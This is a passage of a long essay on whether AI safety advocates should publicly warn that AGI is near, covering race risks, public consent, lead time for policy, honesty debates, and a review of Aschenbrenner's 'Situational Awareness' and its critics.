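Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, also had trouble trusting OpenAI. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared Altman's post to ExxonMobil promising to handle climate change superbly someday while carrying on business as usual. He wondered whether such a company was lying, or whether its profits would keep even honest staff waiting for a final proof that never came. Alexander doubted OpenAI's promises of caution more than its view of the technology. But a reader who distrusted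 the promises might well distrust the forecast too, especially when critics were already calling it marketing.

A critic with nothing to sell could persuade some of these doubters. In the example, suppose that 40% of the 950 people who had heard the claim dismissed it, and that a respected safety researcher now convinces a quarter of them. That makes 95 new believers, nearly twice as many as the 50 who had never heard. In general, the harm of the warning, as a share of what it would have been if nobody had heard, is

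(1 − h) + h × d × s

where h is the share of potential builders who have heard the claim, d is the share of those who dismissed it, and s is the share of the dismissers whom the critic persuades. With these numbers it comes to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 14.5%, and the warning could add 14 or 15 people to the race instead of 5. That is still far below the original 100. The third premise is false as stated, since the advocate's silence does withhold something, but a weaker version survives in which it withholds much less than it used to.

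Advocates can't easily avoid this by choosing their listeners. A safety researcher's independence makes them worth hearing in a parliament, but also more convincing to a sceptical investor. Some people convinced by a critic would surely also accept the critic's view of the danger and stay out of AI, but Amodei's career suggests that others would not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled working on AI's risks as early as 2016 and facing the "haunting question" of whether to be in the field at all. He later co-founded a frontier lab, reasoning that if careful people refused to build AI, they might leave it to authoritarian powers.

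Nadella's case also raises a doubt about the original argument for silence. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI while its chief executive was not worried about AGI arriving fast. If most of the money comes from people who want a profitable product, then belief in near AGI is a smaller cause of the race than the silent researchers feared, and neither the leaders' statements nor the advocates' warnings affect its speed much.

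### Governments

Counting people ignores differences in their influence. Campos had worried that one mid-sized country could far outspend the AI companies, so a single finance ministry among the last 5% might matter more than all the other newcomers together. If he was right about how little officials knew in late 2022, the leaders' message had barely reached governments by then.

The idea reached governments quickly after that. In his February 2023 post, Altman said that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size, and in July Amodei testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee. By 2026 Amodei was proposing principles for legislation. It had become hard to argue that a safety advocate would be giving officials the idea, at least in Washington. It is less clear how much governments without a frontier lab had taken in, and those are the governments that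 might still decide to start a project.

### Attention and technical detail

Bostrom's reasoning about attention hazards implies that repeating something Altman has said can still do harm, depending on how much attention the repetition adds. *AI 2027* came out six months after Amodei named 2026 as a possible date and three months after Altman said he knew how to build AGI, and Sun wrote that it went so viral that it became an event in itself. The leaders' statements had not exhausted the public's interest. Sun had no figures on who the extra readers were, so it is unclear whether they included many potential builders.

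The argument is weakest when an advocate wants to publish technical reasons for thinking AGI is near. Altman has said that OpenAI knows how to build AGI and that most of the path ahead is "now lit", but he has not explained the method. A safety researcher who gives a date repeats what Altman has announced, but explaining an unpublished way to build AGI may tell OpenAI's competitors something new.

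Some cases are borderline. The commentary *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* lists five properties of Amodei's "country of geniuses": AI that is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts autonomously over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people. The commentator said the list could serve as a checklist for building such a system, and that Anthropic probably uses it that way. But the commentator also thought that three of the five were still significant obstacles, and someone can know which abilities are missing without being close to knowing how to build them.

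### What the leaders left out

The company leaders' statements leave out some of what safety advocates want to say. Kokotajlo was disappointed by a post that Altman published on the day of the interview, apparently *The Gentle Singularity*. He complained that Altman went through 2025, 2026 and 2027 and then described everything as wonderful, with far too little about how to make the AI safe or who would control it.

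Amodei's later essays dealt with safety at length, but he was careful to say that pacing did not mean halting. In November 2026 he offered a first step, which was that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had already compared Amodei's position to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After the new offer, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He wanted the car to stop. A safety advocate who agrees with him cannot assume that any of the chief executives has already made that case.

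## The case for telling the public and governments

Company leaders had made it less risky for safety advocates to say that AGI was near, but advocates still needed a reason to say it. They gave three, often together. The first was that people whose lives AGI would change should have a say before anyone builds it. The second was that laws and treaties take years, so a warning must come early to be useful. The third was that experts who are alarmed should not let officials believe otherwise. Each argument calls for a different kind of warning, and a fact that refutes one may not refute the others.

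### A say before the decision

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed. But in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building. The leading companies all said they wanted democratic deliberation about AI policy, yet they rarely published their most advanced research. Ball and Kokotajlo thought a company could conceivably build, almost entirely in secret, a system that could change the world, with only its staff and perhaps a few senior officials knowing. They considered that imbalance of power incompatible with republican government.

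They proposed four measures. First, a company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, and a government institute could pass on the news without naming the company. The company would reveal what its AI could do but not how the company achieved it, which addresses the old worry about publishing technical reasons. Second, companies would publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Third, they would publish their reasons for thinking the models won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed. Fourth, the law would protect employees who report extreme risks.

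People can accept this argument without believing that AGI is near. Ball and Kokotajlo noted that some forecasters expected AI to matter about as much as word processing over the next decade, while others expected a new species smarter than humans. Someone who gives the second outcome only a 10% chance can still think that everyone it would affect should hear about it.

Transparency gives the public information it needs before it can consent, but no power to refuse. Under the proposals, companies would not need regulators to approve their safety arguments, so citizens who read those arguments and were horrified would still have to persuade a legislature to act.

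In one forum debate about leaving AI to experts, a participant argued that people who have staked their careers on AI weigh its benefits and risks differently from people who just want to live well and see their children do the same. The participant added that even an AGI that worked as intended would impose somebody's values, because "everyone should be free to do what they want" is also a value, and many religious people might find a world built on it empty. Another participant replied that the public might demand AGI sooner if it promised to save their families from dying, an objection that anyone arguing from public consent needs to be able to answer.

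The argument also affects whom to tell. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends persuading the roughly 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine the level of political will. If it is right about who matters, private briefings might be the quickest way to get good policy. But they would do little to secure public consent, since almost everybody affected would learn of the decision only after it was made.

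### Why a warning has to come early

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024. His warning was about the whole industry and the governments around it. NBC DFW reported his judgement that no frontier lab was ready and that "the world is also not ready". He said he wanted to be less biased and thought his research would have more effect outside the company. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he took care to add that OpenAI remained an exciting place for many kinds of work.

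Two months later, in *Time's Up For AI Policy* (2024), Brundage wrote that AI better than humans in nearly every cognitive domain was almost certain to arrive within a few years. He thought decisions over the next few months would shape how governments handled it, and gave as examples the first acts of the new US administration and Congress, a planned British AI bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He argued that anyone who could help should do so at once rather than plan to have an impact several years later.

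Brundage once told effective altruists that forecasting AI might not be the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on the exact date. He later changed his mind because he came to think that most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent, so somebody has to explain credibly why it is. His example was the many warnings about pandemic preparedness before COVID. The example supports his claim, but it is also discouraging, because those warnings came early and did not lead to the preparation they called for.

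The timing can be put as a simple condition. Let T be the number of years until AGI arrives, R the years needed to persuade a government to act, and L the years before the resulting law or treaty takes effect. A warning leads to protection in time only if

R + L < T

If AGI is five years away, persuasion takes one year and legislation takes three, advocates who speak out immediately have a year to spare. If they wait two years, the law will arrive a year after AGI. In 2025, forecasters who extended recent trends thought AI might be able to complete projects of several weeks on its own by 2028, which would leave hardly any time to negotiate a treaty.

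Early warnings may not produce treaties. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that international regimes have usually followed a systemic failure rather than come from foresight alone, as nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl. If AI follows that pattern, governments will wait for a disaster however early the warning comes. But Chatham House also warns that improvising everything during an AI crisis would probably take too long, and recommends preparing measures that states can adopt quickly. The Option Space, a newsletter, similarly advises building institutions and political readiness before a major crisis, while learning from smaller incidents.

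The lead-time argument holds up better in a more modest form. An early warning can be worthwhile if it gets a few officials to draft emergency measures and meet the right experts, even though nobody passes a law until something goes wrong. Such preparation doesn't obviously require warning the general public.

The officials also need to know what to prepare, because an extra three years would help a government little if it had no idea how to use them. In March 2025 the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, a former adviser on AI in the Biden White House, who thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade. Buchanan had been trying to persuade journalists and policymakers to take the possibility more seriously. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* asked what taking it seriously would mean.

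Transparency is one of the few answers that can be put into practice quickly. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported a concern that companies will not have time to prepare suitable safeguards if AGI comes soon. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses labs' safety work, pointed out that Anthropic had no plan to reach the security AGI would require by 2026, when its own chief executive had suggested AGI could arrive. Transparency would at least let outsiders learn that a company is unprepared, even if they can't make it ready in time.

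Advocates also disagree about whether urgency persuades officials. An acquaintance of Konrad Seifert's wanted everyone to tell diplomats, loudly and publicly, that humanity could be over in two or three years without an international agreement. Seifert replied in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that this treats policymakers as all alike and backfires with a diverse group. He thought advocates should make themselves useful instead of applying more pressure. He and Brundage could both be right about different officials, since a minister who already worries about AI may need a deadline, while one who has never thought about it may dismiss the person giving the warning as a crank.

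### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety field of lying. They had spoken to researchers, investors and politicians, and kept hearing the same reasoning. People told them that stopping AGI progress would be great but was infeasible, and that anyone who demanded it would seem extreme and lose influence over the measures that were feasible. People therefore thought it better to promote those measures and be tactical about everything else, without ever stating an outright falsehood.

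In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Alfour answered that hiding a belief in a way that "predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the speaker intends. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP, in which an AI company promises to pause if its models become too dangerous for its safeguards. Many people in AI safety praised these policies in public but said much less about their belief that, in a saner world, all AGI progress would already have stopped.

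The essay argues on moral grounds that people should not mislead the public about grave matters, even if they lose influence by being honest. Its strategic argument is that each silence makes it harder for the next person to speak. When Leahy and Alfour asked for a halt, they were told that most of the field disagreed with them, and companies used that disagreement against them. They wanted the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Open Philanthropy to announce together that a sane world would stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. Safety staff at the labs would say the same, followed by any leaders who agreed, and all of them could then coordinate openly.

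Alfour explained in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, that people find it hard to admit that the race is dangerous because their true opinions are not common knowledge. For example, if ten advisers privately favour a halt but each will say so only after three others have, nobody speaks, and each concludes that the other nine are content. If three speak anyway, the other seven soon follow.

Leahy and Alfour could demand this candour without contradicting Conjecture's secrecy policy, which protected technical work and not opinions about the danger.

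Several readers objected to the word "lying". One said that people would normally call such conduct misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that the essay used a loaded term to put its opponents on the defensive. The reader was right about ordinary usage. Alfour's follow-up defines a lie as "anti-information", anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, which includes accidental lies and much else that most people would not call lying. But the essay's criticism still applies if the word is changed. Huppert and Levine, whose research Chicago Booth describes, define dishonesty as "communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs in others", which can include dodging a question. By that definition, advocates who leave officials with a false picture of their views are dishonest even if they never lie.

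The same reader also argued that compromise can be honest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. In the same way, a researcher can think a perfect society would pause and still promote RSPs in this one. A professional animal advocate added that other social movements would have achieved nothing if they had refused to compromise.

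Leahy and Alfour had accused Paul Christiano, who worked on RSPs at ARC, of "the loudest silence". A commenter pointed out that Christiano had just given his view of a pause in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He believed a long, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware could significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it. The world was not united, and he was less sure about halting large training runs only in the West, which might move development to countries with laxer rules. He still thought that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting policies that would often lead to temporary pauses.

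Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built powerful AI soon on something like the current path. He backed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) because people who disagreed with him about the danger could support them too, and because a badly designed pause might end in a sudden burst of progress, with pause advocates accused of raising a false alarm. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her, and one reader asked how far that explained his preference for RSPs.

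Karnofsky also conceded part of Leahy and Alfour's case. He worried that people could mistake his lack of active advocacy for opposition to outcomes he supported, and he wrote the post partly to prevent that. A compromise is honest, then, if its supporters also say what they would prefer. It is less clear whether a forum post is enough. Leahy and Alfour complained that people stated their compromises more prominently than their real beliefs, and a senator who hears a researcher praise RSPs is unlikely to look up what that researcher wrote for other specialists.

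Another reader asked whether most staff at Open Philanthropy and the labs even believed the statement that Leahy and Alfour wanted them to sign. If they didn't, they had nothing to confess. This is a serious problem for the essay, because Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations that nobody else could check. If people in the field treat silence as concealed agreement, they will end up accusing others of dishonesty who merely disagree. Asking people directly is fairer, and Leahy and Alfour also suggested this.

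At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then asked about jobs. Altman also talked about jobs. The AI researcher Gary Marcus then told the senators that Altman had not named his worst fear. Pressed again, Altman said it was that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". A commenter on the essay called this a lie of omission and thought such omissions encouraged people to dismiss the whole subject as marketing. Altman could reply that extinction is a kind of significant harm, but a senator was unlikely to realize that he meant extinction.

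### Researchers inside the AI companies

Nate Soares of MIRI later applied the honesty argument to safety researchers at the labs. He argued that saying AI carries a lot of risk is very different from saying "please shut everyone down including me", and he had heard elected officials remark that people at the labs weren't saying the latter. He asked only that researchers who believed it mention in passing, at the start or end of a podcast about technical work, that the situation is crazy and that the world would do better to stop.

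A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that public warnings by lab employees would achieve much. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, was already giving such warnings, and the researcher would have been shocked if more than 50 lab employees out of thousands agreed to join him. Companies control who speaks to the media and often insist on editing podcasts. An employee who embarrassed the company would probably lose permission to give interviews, and senior managers might come to see all safety researchers as troublemakers. The researcher thought it more useful to argue for safer methods internally, and accepted that, as a result, people who watched a recent interview might draw some false conclusions about the researcher's views.

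Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. If a company punished a researcher for a passing remark that many leading scientists would agree with, he considered that a good reason to leave and explain why in public. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind agreed with him and recalled feeling a vague fear of speaking out while at the companies, often without a concrete reason.

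Both accepted that a cheerful technical interview can mislead its audience. They disagreed mostly about whether influence inside the company does enough good to justify that risk. Outsiders have trouble judging this because they can't see what private influence achieves.

### What a government may conclude

Campos had warned in 2022 that a government told about AGI might decide to build it. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this danger as a dip in a curve. A government that barely thinks about AGI might still slow AI down because voters are worried about jobs, deepfakes or their children, and one that fully understands superintelligence might do so because nobody knows how to control it. A government between these two stages sees AGI mainly as a source of overwhelming power and is most likely to race for it.

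*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* attributes the dip to securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Advocates may intend AI to be seen as the threat, but China is a more familiar threat and has an obvious solution, which is to win. The essay cites the Baruch Plan, a proposal made after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed because each government involved put its own security first, even though they knew how dangerous nuclear weapons were.

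Sputnik is a similar case. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet advances until the satellite made them impossible to ignore. Less than a year later Congress was putting billions into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. The alarm was very effective, but its effect was to make the United States speed up. The comparison has limits, since a rival's satellite is more likely to prompt a race than a warning that nobody can control the technology.

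Advocates can influence which lesson an audience draws, but they can't control it. The essay on the valley notes that national security thinking has sometimes supported restraint, as in the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. It recommends separating the general technology race with China from a race to superintelligence. It also acknowledges that government "awakeness" combines several different things, and that the curve is illustrative and not based on measurements. Whether real warnings have led governments toward caution or toward racing is an empirical question.

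If the valley exists, a partial warning may be worse than none. Advocates who tell a minister that AGI is near and enormously powerful, but leave out their belief that everyone should stop developing it because that seems too extreme, give the minister a strong reason to race. Anyone who raises the subject with officials should therefore tell them their full view, for reasons of both honesty and prudence.

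### If the warning speeds up development

Suppose that a warning does bring AGI closer. The lead-time argument then depends on how much closer, compared with how much sooner governments begin to prepare. If the warning moves the start of preparation forward by P years and the arrival of AGI forward by A years, the change in preparation time is

P − A

If a warning leads a government to start preparing three years sooner but also makes AGI arrive one year sooner, the government gains two years to prepare. With those numbers reversed, it loses two years. Even when there is a gain, the argument for warning fails if the government spends the extra time building its own AGI.

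The consent argument depends less on speed. People may reasonably want to know about a danger even if telling them makes it somewhat worse, and nobody can ask their permission to keep it secret without revealing it. But they also need time to act on the information, and they won't get to take part in the decision if the warning sets off a race that ends before the next election.

The honesty argument still supports a rule against misleading people, but it doesn't by itself oblige a researcher to campaign or to volunteer a date for AGI. She could avoid misleading officials by telling them that she is alarmed but won't say publicly when she expects AGI, because she thinks giving a date would speed it up.

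Leahy and Alfour went further, writing that people should be publicly honest even if they think it raises the chance of doom, because deception has more unintended consequences than deceivers expect. In a follow-up, Alfour allowed exceptions, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. A researcher in 2017 who believed that talk of short timelines endangered everyone could have claimed such an exception. She would have found it harder to justify giving donors one estimate in private while her organisation gave the public a less alarming one.

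## Situational Awareness: why it was published and what critics objected to

Leopold Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people. In June 2024, after leaving OpenAI, he published *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS*, a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. Advocates of openness had asked for this kind of early and candid warning. But Aschenbrenner also argued that America had to get there before China, which was the conclusion Campos had feared in 2022 that a government would draw from a warning about AGI.

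The essays soon reached people outside the field. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, cautioned that Aschenbrenner relied on a lot of speculation and projection, but praised the series as a useful summary of what powerful people in Silicon Valley were telling one another.

### Why AGI by 2027 seemed plausible

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first long essay of the series, he added two trends together. The computing power that companies used to train leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year, and better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result by about another half an OOM a year. He called the total "effective compute".

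*Situational Awareness* estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It compares the resulting improvement to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. It projects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and therefore a second jump of similar size.

Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher than the trends he told readers to trust. Those trends, half an order of magnitude a year each from compute and algorithmic efficiency, would multiply effective compute by 10,000 in four years, but he predicted 100,000. The extra factor of ten seems to come from a training cluster costing over $100 billion, which he thought plausible and said Microsoft and OpenAI were rumoured to be planning.

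He also counted on "unhobbling", his word for removing handicaps that stop a model from using what it has learned. Models used to answer hard mathematical problems immediately, and they did much better once they could work through them step by step. He cited tests by METR in which further training, tools and supporting software raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, with the same base model.

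Aschenbrenner thought letting models work for longer might bring a much larger gain. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (pieces of text) when reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use millions would have the equivalent of months. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could train like a new employee and leave to work on a project alone for weeks. By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expected it to automate nearly every job that people can do remotely.

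Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the error bars were large. Developers had already trained their models on much of the internet, and progress could stall unless they found ways for models to learn more from limited data. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

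The step from effective compute to jobs probably needs the most scrutiny. A straight line on a graph does not show the point at which a model can replace a researcher. Aschenbrenner relied on his comparison with schoolchildren to locate that point, and he called the comparison highly imperfect.

Aschenbrenner took 2027 seriously despite not knowing where the threshold for AGI was, because he thought people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) rather than years. Suppose someone believes that AGI requires anywhere from 0 to 20 OOMs more than GPT-4, with every value equally likely. If developers gain 5 OOMs by the end of 2027, that person should give AGI a 25% chance by then. Someone who spread the same uncertainty evenly over the next 50 years would give those four years only 8%. Aschenbrenner expected spending to reach its practical limit around 2030 and progress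 to slow afterwards, so he placed the single most likely year for AGI late in this decade, though he accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the median.

### From AGI to a government project

Aschenbrenner expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI could do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of AGIs might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a reader's digest of the series, explains that companies would only have to automate AI research for this to happen, not every kind of work.

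In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would then decide military power, and he used the Gulf War of 1991 as an illustration. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, he thought, a lead of one to three years might be equally decisive. He thought such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by making it possible to find every submarine or send millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles.

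Aschenbrenner rated China's best models as comparable to those of second-tier American labs, but saw two ways for it to catch up. It could build power plants and data centres faster than the United States, and it could steal American algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimated that stolen algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten times larger. A thief could also take the finished model, which is just a large file. According to him, Google DeepMind placed its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offered a chance of withstanding attacks by the most capable states.

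He also argued that the American lead would improve safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, but a country only two months ahead would not dare to stop. Once it was clear that the United States would win, the American government could offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for limits on dangerous uses.

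In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028. *Summary of Situational Awareness* describes this as nationalising AGI research, but he expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. He thought that no startup could resist a determined foreign spy agency, and that nobody should leave a weapon this powerful to a chief executive.

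These recommendations don't all depend on the same premises. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the series, observes that the case for a government takeover requires rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that remains controllable. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only about a third. The case for better security requires much weaker assumptions, since even a company that expects AGI in 2045 has reason to stop people from stealing its most valuable work.

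### Why he told the public

Announcing the series, Aschenbrenner wrote that virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming. He thought perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI labs, understood the situation. In *Parting Thoughts*, he wrote that his scariest realisation was that no "crack team" of scientists and officials was on its way to deal with it. He hoped some readers would take the essays as a call to duty. He considered it important to be concrete, so he described the single path he thought most likely, though he was sure he had important parts of it wrong.

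Aschenbrenner wanted to warn officials early partly because of the COVID pandemic. In late February 2020 he was in despair because hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expected the government to respond to AGI just as late and as clumsily, and wanted it to start a couple of years sooner so that it could secure the labs and prepare the officials who would be in charge. Brundage made a similar argument for lead time later in 2024, but Aschenbrenner wanted the time used to prepare for a national project.

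Aschenbrenner maintained that his main claim in *The Project* was descriptive rather than normative. He argued that the government would step in regardless, but that people could still influence when it did so, which allies joined and whether the programme was competent. That gave him a coherent reason to publish a prediction of something he thought inevitable. But he also called The Project the only sane option and wrote that "earlier seems better", so he was plainly advocating it as well as predicting it. And if an essay can affect when a government acts, it may also affect whether it acts.

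Aschenbrenner's historical model was Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw early that an atomic bomb was possible. Szilard warned the American government privately, drafting the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, and urged his fellow physicists to keep their results from the Nazis. Aschenbrenner wanted the same secrecy for algorithms, but he published his claim that the winner of the AI race would dominate the world on a public website that officials in Beijing could also read. He seems to have thought he needed a wide audience, because in his account of the Manhattan Project the government acted only after most scientists had come to believe a bomb was possible.

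Aschenbrenner was also more open about methods than MIRI had been. He wrote that the labs would probably get around the shortage of text with synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and he explained why teaching models to reason for longer might produce a large gain. Earlier safety researchers would have hesitated to publish such reasons. Aschenbrenner said he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. The leading labs were already working on these approaches, so he probably told them little, but a government that had not been following the field could have learned more.

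### The investment fund

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company considered this a leak. He then launched an investment fund focused on AGI alongside the essays. An undated course page from Aalborg University identifies the fund as Situational Awareness LP, with more than $1.5 billion under management.

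Aschenbrenner's fund gave him a financial reason to want people to believe him. Investors who expect AGI soon are more likely to put money into his fund. Many chip and power companies would also become more valuable if the United States built everything he recommended.

Aschenbrenner disclosed in *Parting Thoughts* that he had gone "all-in leveraged long Nvidia" in early 2023, meaning that he had made a magnified bet on the chipmaker's shares. He did this more than a year before the essays came out, so he probably believed in the AI boom before he had a fund to promote. But the timing doesn't show whether he was sincere, because a cynical promoter would also buy shares before publicly predicting a boom.

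Some of his recommendations are also hard to explain by a profit motive. He accepted that strict security would slow the labs' research, and he wanted a government-led project to take over from companies whose success an AI investor would normally welcome. The fund is a good reason to check his figures, which readers can do because he published them with their sources.

### Objections from people who shared his timeline

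Many critics in AI safety accepted that AGI might be close. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post by someone worried that the community was too confident about short timelines, said that people had criticised *Situational Awareness* for contributing to an arms race, but that the community seemed generally positive about its predicted dates.

One LessWrong reader used a forecast close to Aschenbrenner's for personal planning but still had a "pretty strong allergic reaction" to the essays. The reader objected to how they tried to win people over, by implying that a small circle of the smartest people already knew the truth, that those who joined early could get rich, that the geopolitical outcome was inevitable and that the most admired people would one day work on The Project. The reader also objected to a burst of praise on launch day that looked coordinated, and felt that Aschenbrenner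 had written the piece to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Another participant answered that these were factual claims and that there was nothing wrong with making them if they were true. The first reader replied with an imaginary conversation in which someone asks about a trading firm's finances and is told only that its engineers are brilliant and the market is bound to rise, both of which might be true without answering the question.

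The criticism is fair to some passages. Aschenbrenner wrote that the smartest people in the field had converged on his view, which gives outsiders no way to check whether the view is right. The criticism is less fair to the essay on AGI by 2027, where he set out his estimates and listed ways they could be wrong.

The same reader guessed that in 2016 the community would have shunned anyone who published such a piece, and that effective altruism conferences might have withdrawn the author's speaking invitations the following year. This was one person's impression, and the reader asked others for theirs. It fits recollections that people kept quiet around 2017, and suggests that the old norm discouraged people from promoting a race to AGI as well as from saying when it might arrive.

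### The securitisation critique

*Against Aschenbrenner*, published on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2024, made the most developed case that the essays would help create the race they described. It drew on securitisation theory, which holds that the facts alone don't determine which issues people treat as threats to survival. Hardly anyone would expect a country to bomb a neighbour's power station because its air pollution killed ten people a year across the border, but bombing a launch site becomes a real option if a missile fired from it kills five.

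An issue becomes a security matter in this sense only when someone with standing declares that it threatens the survival of something, such as a nation or all of humanity, and an audience accepts the claim. What is said to be under threat affects which remedies seem reasonable. People who see a threat to their nation may favor building strength and defeating rivals, while governments that see a threat to everyone have more reason to restrain one another.

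The historical evidence came from Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, which examined how the great powers had responded to threats such as nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Sears found that they failed to act adequately when concern for national survival outweighed concern for humanity. After 1945, for example, the great powers came to fear losing an arms race more than the bomb itself. The appeal to humanity at least partly succeeded in other cases, including the ozone layer, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons.

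*Against Aschenbrenner* then argued that Aschenbrenner had framed AGI mainly as a matter of national security. His essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of the word "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the risk that AGI poses to everyone. The paper concluded that Aschenbrenner was creating the danger he claimed to describe, because once officials believe that national survival depends on AI supremacy, they will race even without a real competitor. American officials did something similar during the Cold War, when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

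The word counts are a crude measure. They leave out "mankind", which Aschenbrenner often wrote, and he devoted an essay to controlling superintelligence. The critique also quotes his remark that he was kept awake most by the thought of China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher, the file that makes up the trained model. In the original, he goes on to explain that such a theft would destroy any margin for making superintelligence safe. But the critique is right about his priorities. He expected humanity to be safe if America won, and gave little thought to how it might be safe otherwise.

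Sears's cases are harder to interpret than the critique implies. A bitter rivalry could cause both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the language would not have helped. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer offered no prospect of military dominance, so the great powers gave up less by restricting them than they would by restricting superintelligence. One reader also objected that the critique's definition of failure included failing to deal with the threat, which made part of the conclusion true by definition. The critique's author conceded that the wording was poor and the definition rather slippery.

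Both writers use limits on the spread of nuclear weapons to support their arguments. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts these limits among the partial successes of appealing to humanity. Aschenbrenner cites them as proof that an American lead works. He argues that the United States secured them by offering other countries help with civilian nuclear power and backing the arrangement with its military strength. Both accounts could be partly true.

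### Whether racing makes sense

*Against Aschenbrenner* also argues that the race might be a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security. If superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, a rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack first. Once both sides understood this, they might prefer that neither built superintelligence. The author thought an agreement would be easier to reach now than it was for nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, because nobody has superintelligence yet and neither side can be sure of winning.

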